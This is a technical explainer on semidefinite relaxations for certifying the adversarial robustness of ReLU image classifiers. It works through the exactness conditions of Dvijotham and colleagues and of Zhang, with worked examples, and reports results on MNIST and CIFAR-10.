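The last line is at most 3.5, with equality only at (1, 1). With a threshold of t = 3.6, the semidefinite relaxation certifies the property, but the triangle relaxation does not.

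Network A fails the test. At (1, 0), its gradient is (2, 0) and both margins are 1, so the test matrix has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The −1 is the entry for x2, and because the derivative with respect to x2 is zero, the box supplies no downward curvature in that direction to offset the parabolas. The other points on the edge x1 = 1 fail for the same reason, except the two ends, where one neuron's input is exactly zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The relaxation is indeed inexact for this network, giving 2.41 when the true maximum is 2.

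Network B needs both of its changes to satisfy the condition. The weight of 0.5 makes F depend on x2 near the maximum, so there is a single worst input instead of a whole edge of them. The added constants keep the second neuron away from zero at (1, 1).

### Gradient times margin

Dvijotham and colleagues also give a simpler condition, which is stricter but easier to interpret. Let σ be the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Theorem 1's condition holds if, for every input i and every neuron j,

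|g_i|/ε_i ≥ σ²·max(c_j, 0)/(2·s_j).

Dividing the gradient and the margins by σ normalises them, and the condition then reads:

normalised gradient × normalised margin ≥ degree of nonconvexity × perturbation size.

The positive weights in c determine how nonconvex the problem is. If c has none, φ is concave and PGD can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Positive weights can create such maxima, and the larger the weights are, the steeper φ must be, or the wider the margins, for the condition to hold. On Network B, the simpler condition holds with equality, because the smallest |g_i|/ε_i is 0.5, which equals σ² = 2 times the largest max(c_j, 0)/(2·s_j), ¼.

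Varying r in the box [−r, r]² for Network B shows how the perturbation size affects exactness. Up to r = 0.5, neither neuron can switch, so F is linear on the box and even the triangle bound is exact. Theorem 1 guarantees that the semidefinite bound is exact up to r = √1.5, or about 1.22. The corner (r, r) is the worst input for every r, so beyond 1.22 the test fails even though it is applied at the global maximum.

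### Several hidden layers

Theorem 2 extends the result to deep networks. Let g_k be the derivatives of φ with respect to the outputs of layer k, and s_k the margins of that layer's neurons. The input layer must satisfy almost the same condition as before, with

diag(|g_0|/ε) − W_0ᵀ·diag(max(g_1, κ_1)/(2·θ_1·s_1))·W_0

positive semidefinite. For each later layer k, the matrix

diag(max(g_{k−1}, κ_{k−1})/s_{k−1}) − W_{k−1}ᵀ·diag(max(g_k, κ_k)/(4·θ_k·(1 − θ_{k−1})·s_k))·W_{k−1}

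must be positive semidefinite too. The theorem applies if some choice of the numbers θ_k and κ_k satisfies all the conditions at once.

Each θ_k lies between 0 and 1 (the proof sets it to 1 for the last layer) and splits layer k's downward curvature between the conditions for the layers before and after it. Each κ_k is nonnegative. Without the κ_k, a hidden neuron with a negative derivative would supply no curvature to the layer above. Raising κ_k makes the condition above layer k easier to meet and the condition below it harder to meet.

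These demands can conflict after adding just one neuron to Network B, making the output ReLU(F − 1). The maximum is 2.5, again at (1, 1), where the new neuron's margin is also 2.5, well above zero. With κ_1 = 0, the condition between the hidden layers requires θ_1 to be at most 0.65, while the condition at the input requires it to be at least about 0.85. Raising κ_1 doesn't resolve the conflict, so Theorem 2 can't establish exactness, even though the worst input is the same as before. The bound may still be exact, but Zhang later found that the semidefinite relaxation is usually loose with several hidden layers.

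### What a failed test means

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x − 0.75) with x in [−1, 1] has a maximum of 0.25 at x = 1, where the derivative is 1 and the margin is 0.25. The test fails because it gives 1 − 1/(2 × 0.25) = −1. The relaxation's bound is still exact, because interval arithmetic limits the neuron's output to 0.25 and the relaxation includes that limit.

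If the condition holds at the worst input, the relaxation returns φ* even if the verifier never runs the test. Running the test can turn the result of an attack into a proof. Suppose PGD stops at a corner of the box where every derivative points outwards. If the matrix for that corner passes, the corner is the global maximum and the verifier has φ* without solving a semidefinite programme. For one hidden layer, the test takes a single eigenvalue computation. If the matrix fails, PGD may have stopped at a local maximum that isn't global, or the condition may be too strict.

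It probably is too strict for many image classifiers. A positive semidefinite matrix has no negative entry on its diagonal, so the condition on a network with one hidden layer implies

|g_i|/ε_i ≥ Σ_j max(c_j, 0)·W_ji²/(2·s_j)

for each input separately. In an image, one pixel whose effects through different neurons nearly cancel is enough to break the condition, and so is one positively weighted neuron that is close to switching. Dvijotham and colleagues don't report checking the condition on any trained network.

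Later conditions do not require finding a local maximum first. Azuma and colleagues study DeepSDP, a related semidefinite relaxation, on networks with one hidden layer. They prove that it is exact for a single neuron if the bias satisfies an inequality, and for ellipsoidal input regions without further assumptions. They reduce a third case, box input regions, to the single-neuron case. According to *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026), which builds on these results, the box case requires a diagonal weight matrix. Each neuron then depends only on its own input, so this case excludes the shared inputs that make Network A difficult.

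### Does adversarial training provide the linearity?

Dvijotham and colleagues argue that their relaxation is likely to be exact for robust networks because adversarial training makes networks locally linear. They cite *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), in which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took ordinarily trained image classifiers and trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. This sharply reduced the curvature of the loss (the training error) around the 100 test images where they measured it.

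Attack results in the same paper also suggest that the extra training made the loss closer to linear. Before it, the CIFAR-10 classifier kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. Afterwards, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is close to linear, one step does nearly as well as 20 because the first gradient already points towards the worst input.

These curvature measurements were made around clean images, but the theorem needs wide margins at the worst input, which is usually at the edge of the box. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) searched the whole box for the largest difference between the loss and its linear approximation at the centre, using CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The difference was around 10 when training used attacks of one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more.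 Adversarial training therefore promotes linearity only if the training attack is strong enough. If the attack is weak, the network can learn a loss so convoluted that a few gradient steps fail to find the adversarial examples that still exist.

A loss can be nearly linear even when margins are narrow, because many neurons can switch on the way to the worst input if each changes the slope only slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, counted the switches with an algorithm that finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. They found many pieces between an image and its adversarial version. Networks from adversarial training, and especially from a form of certified training called DiffAI, had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. Patel and Montúfar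 (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that the density of linear pieces around the data limits how much the network's output varies there. This is a theoretical reason to associate fewer pieces with robustness, but it doesn't show that robust training must widen the margins.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, come closest to measuring margins. They added noise to test images and recorded the fraction of neurons that kept their state. Adversarial training made the linear pieces significantly larger around the images, but not around random inputs far from the data. The network also stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation size used in training.

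But they also found that adversarial training shrinks the factors by which the network amplifies small changes to its input, so φ is likely to be less steep. This works against Theorem 1, which needs a steep φ as well as wide margins. Shrinking all the weights in c by the same factor does no harm, because both sides of the condition shrink equally. But if φ is flatter because the contributions of different neurons cancel, the condition is harder to meet. None of these papers measures gradients and margins together at the worst input, so they support the premise about linearity without showing that the theorem's condition holds.

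### An algorithm without a semidefinite solver

Standard semidefinite solvers can't handle the relaxation for large networks, so Dvijotham and colleagues developed the algorithm PGD-SDP. It applies projected gradient steps to the multipliers to produce upper bounds, and isn't an attack despite its name.

The algorithm maximises a tangent plane to L instead of L itself. A concave function lies below its tangent plane at any point, so the plane's maximum over the box is a valid upper bound for any choice of tangent point. That maximum is easy to find by setting each variable to one end of its range. The algorithm then adjusts the tangent point along with the multipliers to lower the bound.

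L must still be concave. In a deep network, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, and Theorem 3 uses this to replace the single large matrix condition with a smaller one for each pair of adjacent layers, without weakening the bound. The smaller conditions still involve full matrices, so the algorithm adds two restrictions. It makes the auxiliary matrices that link the layers diagonal and replaces positive semidefiniteness with diagonal dominance, which means each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every symmetric matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, but not every positive semidefinite matrix has it.

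Diagonal dominance gives an explicit formula for multipliers ν large enough to keep L concave. The verifier can therefore choose the other multipliers freely, except that some must be non-negative, and every step yields a sound bound. The verifier stops when the bound reaches zero or after a fixed number of steps. For convolutional networks, a step takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes. The number of steps varied from a few hundred to tens of thousands and did not correlate strongly with network size.

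These restrictions can loosen the bound, but Theorem 4 gives a condition under which even the restricted version is exact. The matrices of Theorem 2 must satisfy a form of diagonal dominance, which is stricter than being positive semidefinite. Network B just meets this requirement, because in the row for x2 the term |g_2|/ε_2 is 0.5 and the entries to subtract from it also add up to 0.5. If the box grows to [−1.1, 1.1]², the network still meets the condition of Theorem 1 but not that of Theorem 4. An extended version of the algorithm rescales the variables before applying diagonal dominance, which for Network B removes the whole difference between the two conditions. Dathathri and colleagues later removed the restriction with a first-order solver for the full relaxation.

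### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST experiments use three networks from Raghunathan and colleagues, with ε = 0.1. The table gives error rates, and its last three columns are upper bounds. The full semidefinite relaxation was tested on only 1,000 of the 10,000 images.

| Network | Training | PGD attack | PGD-SDP | Triangle relaxation | Full semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
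| Grad-NN | Certified, with a bound on gradients | 14.43% | 16.32% | 97% | 18% |
| LP-NN | Certified, with a linear relaxation | 18.73% | 18.97% | 22% | 20% |
| PGD-NN | Adversarial | 9% | 67% | 78% | 20% |

On LP-NN, the attack and PGD-SDP together leave 0.24% of the images undecided. On Grad-NN, the gap is under two percentage points, and the triangle relaxation certifies almost nothing. PGD-SDP's figures for these two networks are lower than those of the full relaxation, which looks odd because PGD-SDP is a restricted version of it. Testing on different sets of images may explain some of the difference, since a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.2 points. PGD-SDP also started from tighter limits on the neurons than interval arithmetic provides.

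PGD-NN is the only verification-agnostic network of the three, so it is the best test of the argument about adversarial training. On this network, PGD-SDP certifies 33% of images and the full relaxation certifies about 80%. (Raghunathan and colleagues reported 18% uncertified, not 20%.) Nearly half of the images are therefore robust even though PGD-SDP can't certify them. An exact bound would be negative for these images, so Theorem 4's condition must fail on them, unless the optimiser stopped too early despite being allowed up to 100,000 steps per problem. The full relaxation took about 8,100 seconds per image, compared with 130 for PGD-SDP.

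Dvijotham and colleagues also computed the largest perturbation that each method could certify on PGD-NN. PGD-SDP certified a larger perturbation than the triangle relaxation for about 40% of the images, and the improvement exceeded 10% for one image in ten.

For CIFAR-10, they trained convolutional networks on a mixture of ordinary, adversarial and IBP losses and used ε = 2/255. These networks aren't verification-agnostic, because their training included the IBP loss.

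| Hidden neurons | Error on clean images | PGD attack | PGD-SDP | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 26.1% | 45.3% | 95.5% | 97% |
| 8,300 | 24.5% | 49.1% | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| 47,000 | 29.27% | 46.74% | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| 47,000 | 26.3% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| 47,000 | 24.5% | 43.2% | 85.4% | 91.1% |

PGD-SDP improves on the triangle relaxation by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on the smaller networks and by 5.5 to 5.9 on the larger ones. These gains are small compared with the remaining gap on the larger networks, where the bound is still 19 to 42 points above the error that the attack finds. According to the paper, the weight on the IBP loss decreases from row to row within each size, making the networks harder to verify. The results for the three larger networks fit this, but those for the two smaller ones show the opposite, so their rows may be in the wrong order. The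 paper also says that the advantage over the triangle relaxation shrinks as the IBP weight rises, but on the larger networks it hardly changes. Verification took about 100 seconds per image on the smaller networks and 1,000 on the larger ones.

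## A geometric test of exactness for one neuron, one layer and several layers

Zhang's 2020 analysis concerns the smallest change to the input that produces a given outcome, rather than the largest violation inside a fixed box. The certificate is therefore a lower bound on a distance. A loose relaxation underestimates that distance, which makes the network look easier to attack than it is.

### The distance to a target output

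Let a be the original input, f(x) the outputs of the last hidden layer, q a target for these outputs and ρ a radius. The problem is to

minimise |x − a| subject to |f(x) − q| ≤ ρ,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. An ordinary attack only has to lift a wrong class above the right one. Zhang replaces that requirement with a target because the relaxation is then easier to analyse, and comes back to the ordinary attack afterwards.

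The relaxation is Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite relaxation without its limits on individual neurons. It replaces each number with a vector whose coordinate along a fixed unit vector e represents that number. For a single neuron z = ReLU(x), it minimises |x − a·e| over vectors x and z. The vector z must lie in the spherical cap that the ReLU constraints allow for x, and within ρ of the point q·e.

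### Two projections

Zhang solves this problem in two stages.

1. Fix x and find the point of the spherical cap closest to the target q·e. If the target is below the cap, the closest point is directly above it, at distance max(0, e·x) − q. If the target is above the cap, the closest point is on the line from the target to the ball's centre, at distance |q·e − x/2| − |x/2|. The correct distance is always the larger of these two numbers.
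2. Among all vectors x for which this distance is at most ρ, find the one closest to a·e.

The second stage projects onto a region that Zhang calls a hyperboloidal cap. Doubling the second formula turns its condition into |2q·e − x| − |x| ≤ 2ρ, which compares the distances from x to two fixed points, 2q·e and the origin. Points for which this difference is constant form one sheet of a hyperboloid, the surface that a hyperbola sweeps out when it rotates about its axis. For q > ρ, the permitted vectors fill the cap, which lies above this sheet and below the plane of vectors with value q + ρ. The cap's major axis is the line through e, where vectors behave like ordinary numbers, and its lowest point on that axis has value q − ρ.

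The relaxation is exact if and only if the second projection lands on the major axis. This always happens when a·e is inside the region or above it. When a·e is below the region, the sheet curves down around it like a dome, and the top of the dome is the true answer. The top is also the nearest point as long as a·e is above the dome's centre of curvature, which lies (q² − ρ²)/ρ below the top. If a·e is below that centre, the sides are closer than the top, so the projection leaves the axis and the bound falls below the true answer.

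### One neuron

Theorem 2.1 works this out for every case. For one neuron, the relaxation is exact if and only if

ρ ≥ |q| or ρ < q/(1 − min(0, a/q)).

If q is positive and a is zero or positive, the second condition is ρ < q, and the two conditions together cover every radius. The bound can be loose only if the neuron is off at the original input (a < 0) and has to switch on. It is then loose for radii from q²/(q + |a|) up to q, a range that widens as |a| grows.

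For target q = 1 and starting point a = −1, the range is 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. The bound is still correct at ρ = 0.5, although the theorem's strict inequality excludes this case. With ρ = 0.4, the neuron must output at least 0.6, so the input has to move from −1 to 0.6, a true distance of 1.6. The relaxation also gives 1.6.

With ρ = 0.75, an output of 0.25 is enough and the true distance is 1.25. The centre of curvature is now only 0.58 below the top of the dome, so the starting point is well past it. The nearest point is on the side, at x = (−0.125, 0.740), where the first coordinate is the neuron's input. Its distance from (−1, 0) is √1.3125, or about 1.146. The matching z has value 0.29, but a real neuron outputs 0 when its input is −0.125, so the input from this solution is not an attack.

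The gap widens as ρ approaches 1. In the loose range, the bound for this example is √(3(1 − ρ²)), which falls smoothly to zero. The true distance is 2 − ρ, which is close to 1 just before ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 it jumps to zero, because an output of 0 becomes acceptable and the input doesn't need to move.

### Why the rank-one solution has to be unique

Zhang requires the solution to be unique because an interior-point solver converges to an optimal matrix of the highest available rank. If there were two different rank-one solutions, they could be mixed into a solution of higher rank, so the solver would not converge to a rank-one solution.

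Suppose the original input is 0 and the two nearest inputs that reach the target are 1 and −1. If the bound has the correct value, each of these inputs gives an optimal matrix, and so does the average of the two matrices. In the average, the entry for the input is 0 and the entry for its square is 1, which describes a vector of length 1 perpendicular to e. Reading the input off this matrix gives 0, the original input, which provides no information about how to attack the network.

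Zhang proves that the rank-one solution is unique exactly when every optimal set of vectors lies along e. Only the input vectors need checking, because if all of a neuron's inputs lie along e, the ReLU constraints force its output to lie along e too.

### One hidden layer

A layer with several neurons has one hyperboloidal cap per neuron, and the neurons share the squared radius ρ² between them. The second stage now has to project all the input vectors together onto the intersection of these caps. Zhang has no complete answer for this case, but Theorem 2.2 gives two sufficient conditions. For f(x) = ReLU(Wx), the relaxation is exact if either of the following holds:

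- ρ ≥ |ReLU(Wa) − q|;
- ρ < q_min/(2(1 + κ)), and every entry of Wa − q is smaller in absolute value than q_min²/(2ρκ).

Here q_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector, as a ratio of lengths, and ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of (WWᵀ)⁻¹.

Under the first condition, the original input already reaches the target, so the distance is zero. The second condition requires every entry of the target to be positive and ρ to be small enough, with the limit depending on κ. The value of κ is at least 1 and becomes large when the neurons' weight vectors are nearly identical. Zhang interprets this to mean that the relaxation tends to be exact when some input actually produces the target, and loose for an intermediate range of radii.

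The second condition is much stricter than necessary. For the single neuron with q = 1 and a = −1, κ is 1 and the condition requires ρ < 0.25, although the relaxation is exact up to ρ = 0.5. The condition also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, which rules out any layer with more neurons than inputs.

### Why a second layer usually breaks exactness

ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), so adding a second ReLU doesn't change the true distances. The relaxation, however, now has a vector z for the first neuron's output and another for the second's. With one layer, z had to lie in a ball of radius ρ around the target, but with two, only the second vector has to lie in that ball, and z can be anywhere in a hyperboloidal cap.

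Zhang explains the effect by fixing z and moving x as close to the start as possible. When a is negative, the distance is then |z| + |a|·cos θ, where θ is the angle between z and e. Turning z away from e reduces the second term. To stay inside the ball, z has to become noticeably longer as it turns, which can cancel this reduction. Along the hyperboloid, z can turn with much less extra length, so the total distance often decreases.

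The formula gives explicit bounds for target 1 and starting point −1.

| Radius ρ | True distance | Bound for ReLU(x) | Bound for ReLU(ReLU(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.890 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.433 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 | 0.583 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.541 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For this starting point, the two-layer bound is loose at every radius between 0 and 1. Starting closer to the switching point helps. For example, from a = −0.5 the two-layer bound is exact up to ρ = 1/3, compared with 2/3 for one layer. The only general guarantee Zhang proves for several layers is that the relaxation is exact, at any depth, when the original input already reaches the target.

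The example isolates the geometry, but a verifier that first computes bounds for each neuron would handle it without difficulty. The second ReLU's input is never negative, so that neuron is stable, and replacing it with an equation reduces the example to the one-layer problem.

### Tests on MNIST networks

Zhang tested these predictions on two networks from ordinary training. One, dense-3, has three fully connected layers of 50 neurons each and takes images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The other takes full 28 × 28 images and has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The tests used the first layer alone, then the first two layers, and so on, over a range of radii, with 1,000 instances per setting. In each instance, the original input was a held-out image and the target was the same layers' output for the preceding image, so at least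 one input was certain to reach the target.

An instance counted as exact if the largest eigenvalue of the solution matrix was more than 1,000 times the second largest, which makes the matrix numerically rank one. The standard solver MOSEK needed 5 to 20 minutes per instance on dense-3 and could not handle the convolutional network. For that network, Zhang used a rank-2 Burer–Monteiro algorithm, which gives each variable a vector with two coordinates, one along e and one perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular coordinates of a local optimum are zero at the input, they are zero at every neuron. The solution is then globally optimal for the relaxation by a known theorem, so the algorithm has found both an exact bound and the input that attains it. The algorithm took 15 to 60 minutes per instance.

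On the convolutional network, the success rate was 100% for one layer and 0% for two or more. As Theorem 2.1 suggests, a single layer was most likely to be loose at intermediate radii and became exact again when ρ was large enough for the original input to qualify. The algorithm performed worse at very small and very large radii, which Zhang attributes partly to numerical problems.

Success of the rank-2 algorithm is strong evidence of exactness, but failure is ambiguous because the search can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Zhang restarted the search from random points and gave up after five attempts. In tests where the relaxation was exact, the algorithm consistently succeeded, typically on the first attempt, so getting stuck is unlikely to explain a success rate of 0%. The eigenvalue test also doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a bound that misses the true distance by 1% fails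 just as a useless one does.

Theorem 2.2 can't fully explain the 100% rate. The first convolutional layer has more neurons than the image has pixels, and the first layer of dense-3 has 50 neurons for 49 inputs. WWᵀ has no inverse in either case, so the theorem's second condition can't apply. Exactness on one layer seems much more common than the theorem guarantees.

### From a target to an ordinary attack

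An ordinary attack succeeds when w·f(x) + b ≤ 0, where w and b are the last layer's weights and constant for the right class minus those for the wrong class. The outputs that satisfy this condition fill a half-space. Zhang places a ball of radius ρ inside the half-space so that it touches the boundary, with its centre at

q = −w·(b/|w|² + ρ/|w|).

Any input that reaches the ball is an adversarial example, so the distance to the ball is at least the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two distances become equal in the limit as ρ grows and the ball fills the half-space.

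For a one-layer network, Zhang found this target infeasible when ρ was below 0.07. The bound was exact from 0.07 to 0.4, loose from 0.4 to 60, and exact again from 60 up, as far as the plotted curves show. In the loose range, the input read off the solution missed the ball but was still misclassified, so the relaxation can produce a good attack even where its bound on the distance to the target is loose.

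The theory implies only that if the relaxation of the ordinary attack is exact, the relaxation of the target problem becomes exact in the limit. Zhang concludes that the general looseness for several layers carries over to ordinary attacks. Strictly, that conclusion requires the target problem's relaxation to be loose in the limit, but the tests on several layers used finite radii.

Exactness does not carry over to ordinary attacks, even for one neuron. With target 1, radius 0.4 and starting point −1, the bound equaled the true distance of 1.6. An ordinary attack that needs an output of at least 0.6 has the same true distance, but the relaxation gives only 1.549. In general, if the neuron starts at a < 0 and must output at least s, the true distance is |a| + s. The relaxation gives this value when s ≥ |a| and 2·√(|a|·s) when s < |a|.

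Theorem 2.2 also doesn't help when ρ is very large. Its second condition requires ρ to be less than a quarter of the smallest entry of q, but the whole vector q is then only about ρ long. The first condition can hold only if the network already misclassifies the original image.

### Agreement with the condition on local linearity

Dvijotham and colleagues expect the semidefinite relaxation to be exact on robust networks, including deep ones, while Zhang finds it usually loose beyond one layer. But their conditions are identical for the ordinary attack with one neuron. The neuron's input at the solution is s, so s is its margin of linearity there, and the perturbation has size ε = |a| + s. Dvijotham and colleagues' Theorem 1 requires 1/ε ≥ 1/(2s), so the margin must be at least half the perturbation. Substituting for ε gives s ≥ |a|, which is Zhang's condition.

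Zhang's geometry and Theorem 2 of Dvijotham and colleagues also agree on ReLU(ReLU(x)). In Zhang's geometry, the two-layer bound for an ordinary attack is exact when s ≥ 2|a|, so the margin must be at least two thirds of the perturbation. Theorem 2 gives the same threshold when its free parameter θ_1 is ¾. A second layer therefore raises the margin needed for exactness but doesn't rule it out. Zhang's tests moved one image's hidden outputs to those of another image, which presumably takes a large perturbation and switches many neurons on or off. In certification, ε is usually small, so the 0% success rate may not hold there.

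Three differences in the set-up also affect whether the relaxation is exact.

The objective is one of them. Dvijotham and colleagues maximise a linear function of the outputs, whereas in Zhang's theorems the outputs must be close to a point. With starting point −1, changing the target of 1 to a requirement of at least 0.6 made an exact bound loose.

Whether the relaxation is exact also depends on the norm. Dvijotham and colleagues let each input vary independently in a box, while Zhang measures Euclidean distance. On Network A, where F = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the true maximum over the box [−1, 1]² is 2, but the relaxation gives 2.41. Over the disc of radius 1, the true maximum is still 2, at the point (1, 0), but the squared lengths of the two input vectors now add up to at most 1 instead of 2. By the parallelogram law, the relaxation's bound is then exactly 2.

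The last difference is that Dvijotham and colleagues include lower and upper activation bounds for every neuron, while Zhang includes none. For a neuron that starts at −1 and must output 0.25, Zhang's relaxation gives a distance of 1, but the true distance is 1.25. Interval bounds limit the output to at most ε − 1 for inputs within ε of −1, so a verifier that uses them gets exactly 1.25.

### Later results

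For one hidden layer, Azuma and colleagues extended the test to DeepSDP, which looks for a small region containing all the network's outputs. They couldn't use Zhang's projections directly, because DeepSDP also has to describe the set of inputs and the set of safe outputs, but they still split the problem into two stages and checked whether the vectors line up with e. DeepSDP is the dual of the programme they analyse, and the two can have different optimal values, so the step from one to the other also has to be checked.

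For deeper networks, the later evidence is experimental. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, return to the ordinary attack and limit the rank of the matrix to r. The problem is exact when r = 1 and loosens into the full semidefinite relaxation as r grows. Their algorithm finds a local optimum for a small r and uses its multipliers to compute a certified bound. If the bound is too far from the local optimum's value, the algorithm raises r by one and continues in a direction that improves the solution. In their experience, r never had to exceed 10.

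The certified bound comes from the dual problem, which is the same for every value of r. This bound can therefore never be better than the bound from the full relaxation, so the results also indicate how tight the full relaxation is. Chiu and Zhang tested MNIST networks from Salman and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, on 1,000 correctly classified images with Euclidean perturbations.

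| Training | Radius | Images that PGD fails to attack | Certified, with activation bounds | Certified, without activation bounds | Certified by the triangle optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 | 209 |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 11 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 728 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 37 |

At radius 1.0, the method left only 12 images undecided on the adversarially trained network. These counts depend only on the bound's sign, but Chiu and Zhang also compared its value with PGD's for ten images, using all nine wrong classes for each. On average, the two values were close at radii where PGD had not yet found a misclassification. The relaxation may therefore be accurate enough to certify most robust images even if it fails Zhang's rank test on two layers. Activation bounds made little difference on the adversarially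 trained network, but they doubled the number of certificates on the ordinary one at radius 0.7.

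## Certifying networks that were not trained to be verified

Chiu and Zhang's networks had only 200 hidden neurons and were trained without regard to any verifier. The semidefinite relaxation still certified most of the images for which PGD found no adversarial example. The first tests of the relaxation, in 2018, also used networks trained for other purposes, and in 2020 a new solver made the relaxation usable on much larger networks.

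### Certificates on foreign networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tried three certificates on Grad-NN, LP-NN and PGD-NN, the MNIST classifiers that Dvijotham and colleagues later used to test PGD-SDP. They used the same 1,000 test images for each, with ε = 0.1. Grad-NN and LP-NN have one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and PGD-NN has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. The table shows the results converted to accuracies.

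| Network | PGD accuracy | Certified by the semidefinite relaxation | Certified by the triangle relaxation | Certified by the gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN (trained with the gradient bound) | 85% | 80% | 3% | 65% |
| LP-NN (trained with a linear relaxation) | 82% | 80% | 78% | 7% |
| PGD-NN (adversarial training) | 91% | 82% | 0% | Not applicable |

The two older certificates work almost only on the networks trained for them. The gradient bound limits how steep the network can be over the whole input space, so it is loose on a network that is steep only far from the data. The triangle relaxation is exact when no neuron switches, and LP-NN is closer to this condition than Grad-NN, with 20% of its hidden neurons switching on a typical input compared with 75%. The semidefinite relaxation certifies about the same share of images on every network, and on LP-NN it slightly outperforms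 the relaxation used to train it. It took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear programme.

The contrast on Grad-NN may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Dathathri and colleagues later reported a verified accuracy of 39.5% for the triangle relaxation on that network, and Maleki, Adibi and colleagues reported 42%.

Raghunathan and colleagues also measured how close PGD came to causing a misclassification. After the attack, the correct class led by an average of 4.5 for certified images, but only 1.2 for the others. They suggest that a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified images. But certifying an image with a narrow margin also requires a tighter bound, so the figures could also mean that these images are robust and the bounds are too loose to prove it.

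### Why not just train a different network?

An alternative is to retrain the network so that it can be verified with little compute. Dathathri and colleagues point out that the training pipeline may be hard to modify, and that some training methods that produce robust networks also make them hard to verify.

Retraining the classifier also doesn't help when the specification contains a trained network. Suppose a classifier must give the same answer when the lighting or a person's skin tone changes. A range for each pixel can't describe such changes, so researchers train a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, and let those numbers vary. The verifier then has to bound the generator and the classifier together, and the generator was trained to produce realistic images, not to be easy to verify.

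Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and certifies the averaged prediction, so its certificate applies to a modified classifier instead of the original network.

### How one eigenvalue gives a valid bound

Dathathri and colleagues built SDP-FO, a first-order solver for the 2018 semidefinite relaxation, meaning that it uses only gradients. It works with the same kind of Lagrangian as PGD-SDP, but it allows any non-negative multipliers and corrects the bound afterwards, rather than restricting the multipliers to keep the Lagrangian concave.

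1. Compute limits for every activation, then shift and rescale the activations so that each lies between −1 and 1. Let x be the vector of all N inputs and activations.
2. Choose multipliers λ ≥ 0. Every constraint is linear or quadratic, so the Lagrangian has the form c + g·x + ½·xᵀHx, where c, g and H depend on λ.
3. Let v = (1, x), and let M be the matrix with 0 in the top left corner, g along the rest of the first row and column, and H in the remaining block. The Lagrangian is then c + ½·vᵀMv.
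4. Choose N + 1 more numbers κ_i ≥ 0 and compute the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M. If it is negative, let δ be its absolute value. Otherwise, let δ = 0.
5. The upper bound on φ* is c + ½·Σ(κ_i + δ).

Adding δ to every κ_i removes any negative eigenvalue, so vᵀMv is at most Σ(κ_i + δ)·v_i². Every v_i lies between −1 and 1, so this sum is at most Σ(κ_i + δ). This bound holds even if λ and κ are not optimal, so the solver can stop at any step with a valid bound. Once the bound is negative, further steps are unnecessary.

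On Network A, starting with λ = 0 and the best κ gives a bound of 4, the same as interval arithmetic. Giving the constraint z·(z − y) ≤ 0 a multiplier λ > 0 for both neurons, and setting the other ReLU multipliers to zero, gives a valid bound of

1 + λ + 1/(2λ)

for a suitable κ. With λ = 1 this is 2.5, and with λ = 1/√2 it is 1 + √2, the optimum of the relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues prove in general that the best choice of λ and κ gives the same bound as the 2018 relaxation with the same activation limits. What they gain is a problem whose only constraints are that λ and κ be non-negative, which the solver enforces by replacing negative values with zero.

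A small negative eigenvalue can still make the bound much looser, because δ appears once for every activation. In a network with 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds about 5 to the bound. The solver can use the numbers κ to avoid such jumps early in the search, although there is always an optimal solution in which all but the first are zero.

### Eigenvectors without a matrix

To improve the multipliers, SDP-FO computes how the smallest eigenvalue changes with them. It finds a unit eigenvector v* for that eigenvalue, holds v* fixed and differentiates v*ᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v* with respect to λ and κ. It then takes a gradient step and repeats.

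The Lanczos algorithm finds v* using only products of the matrix with vectors, so the solver never has to form the matrix. The vector g is the gradient of the Lagrangian at x = 0, and H times a vector is the gradient of a directional derivative. Automatic differentiation, which deep learning software uses for training, computes both. The product with H takes roughly twice as long as a forward and backward pass through the network, and graphics processors are built for this kind of work. Lanczos is approximate, so the reported certificates use an exact eigenvalue computation at the end.

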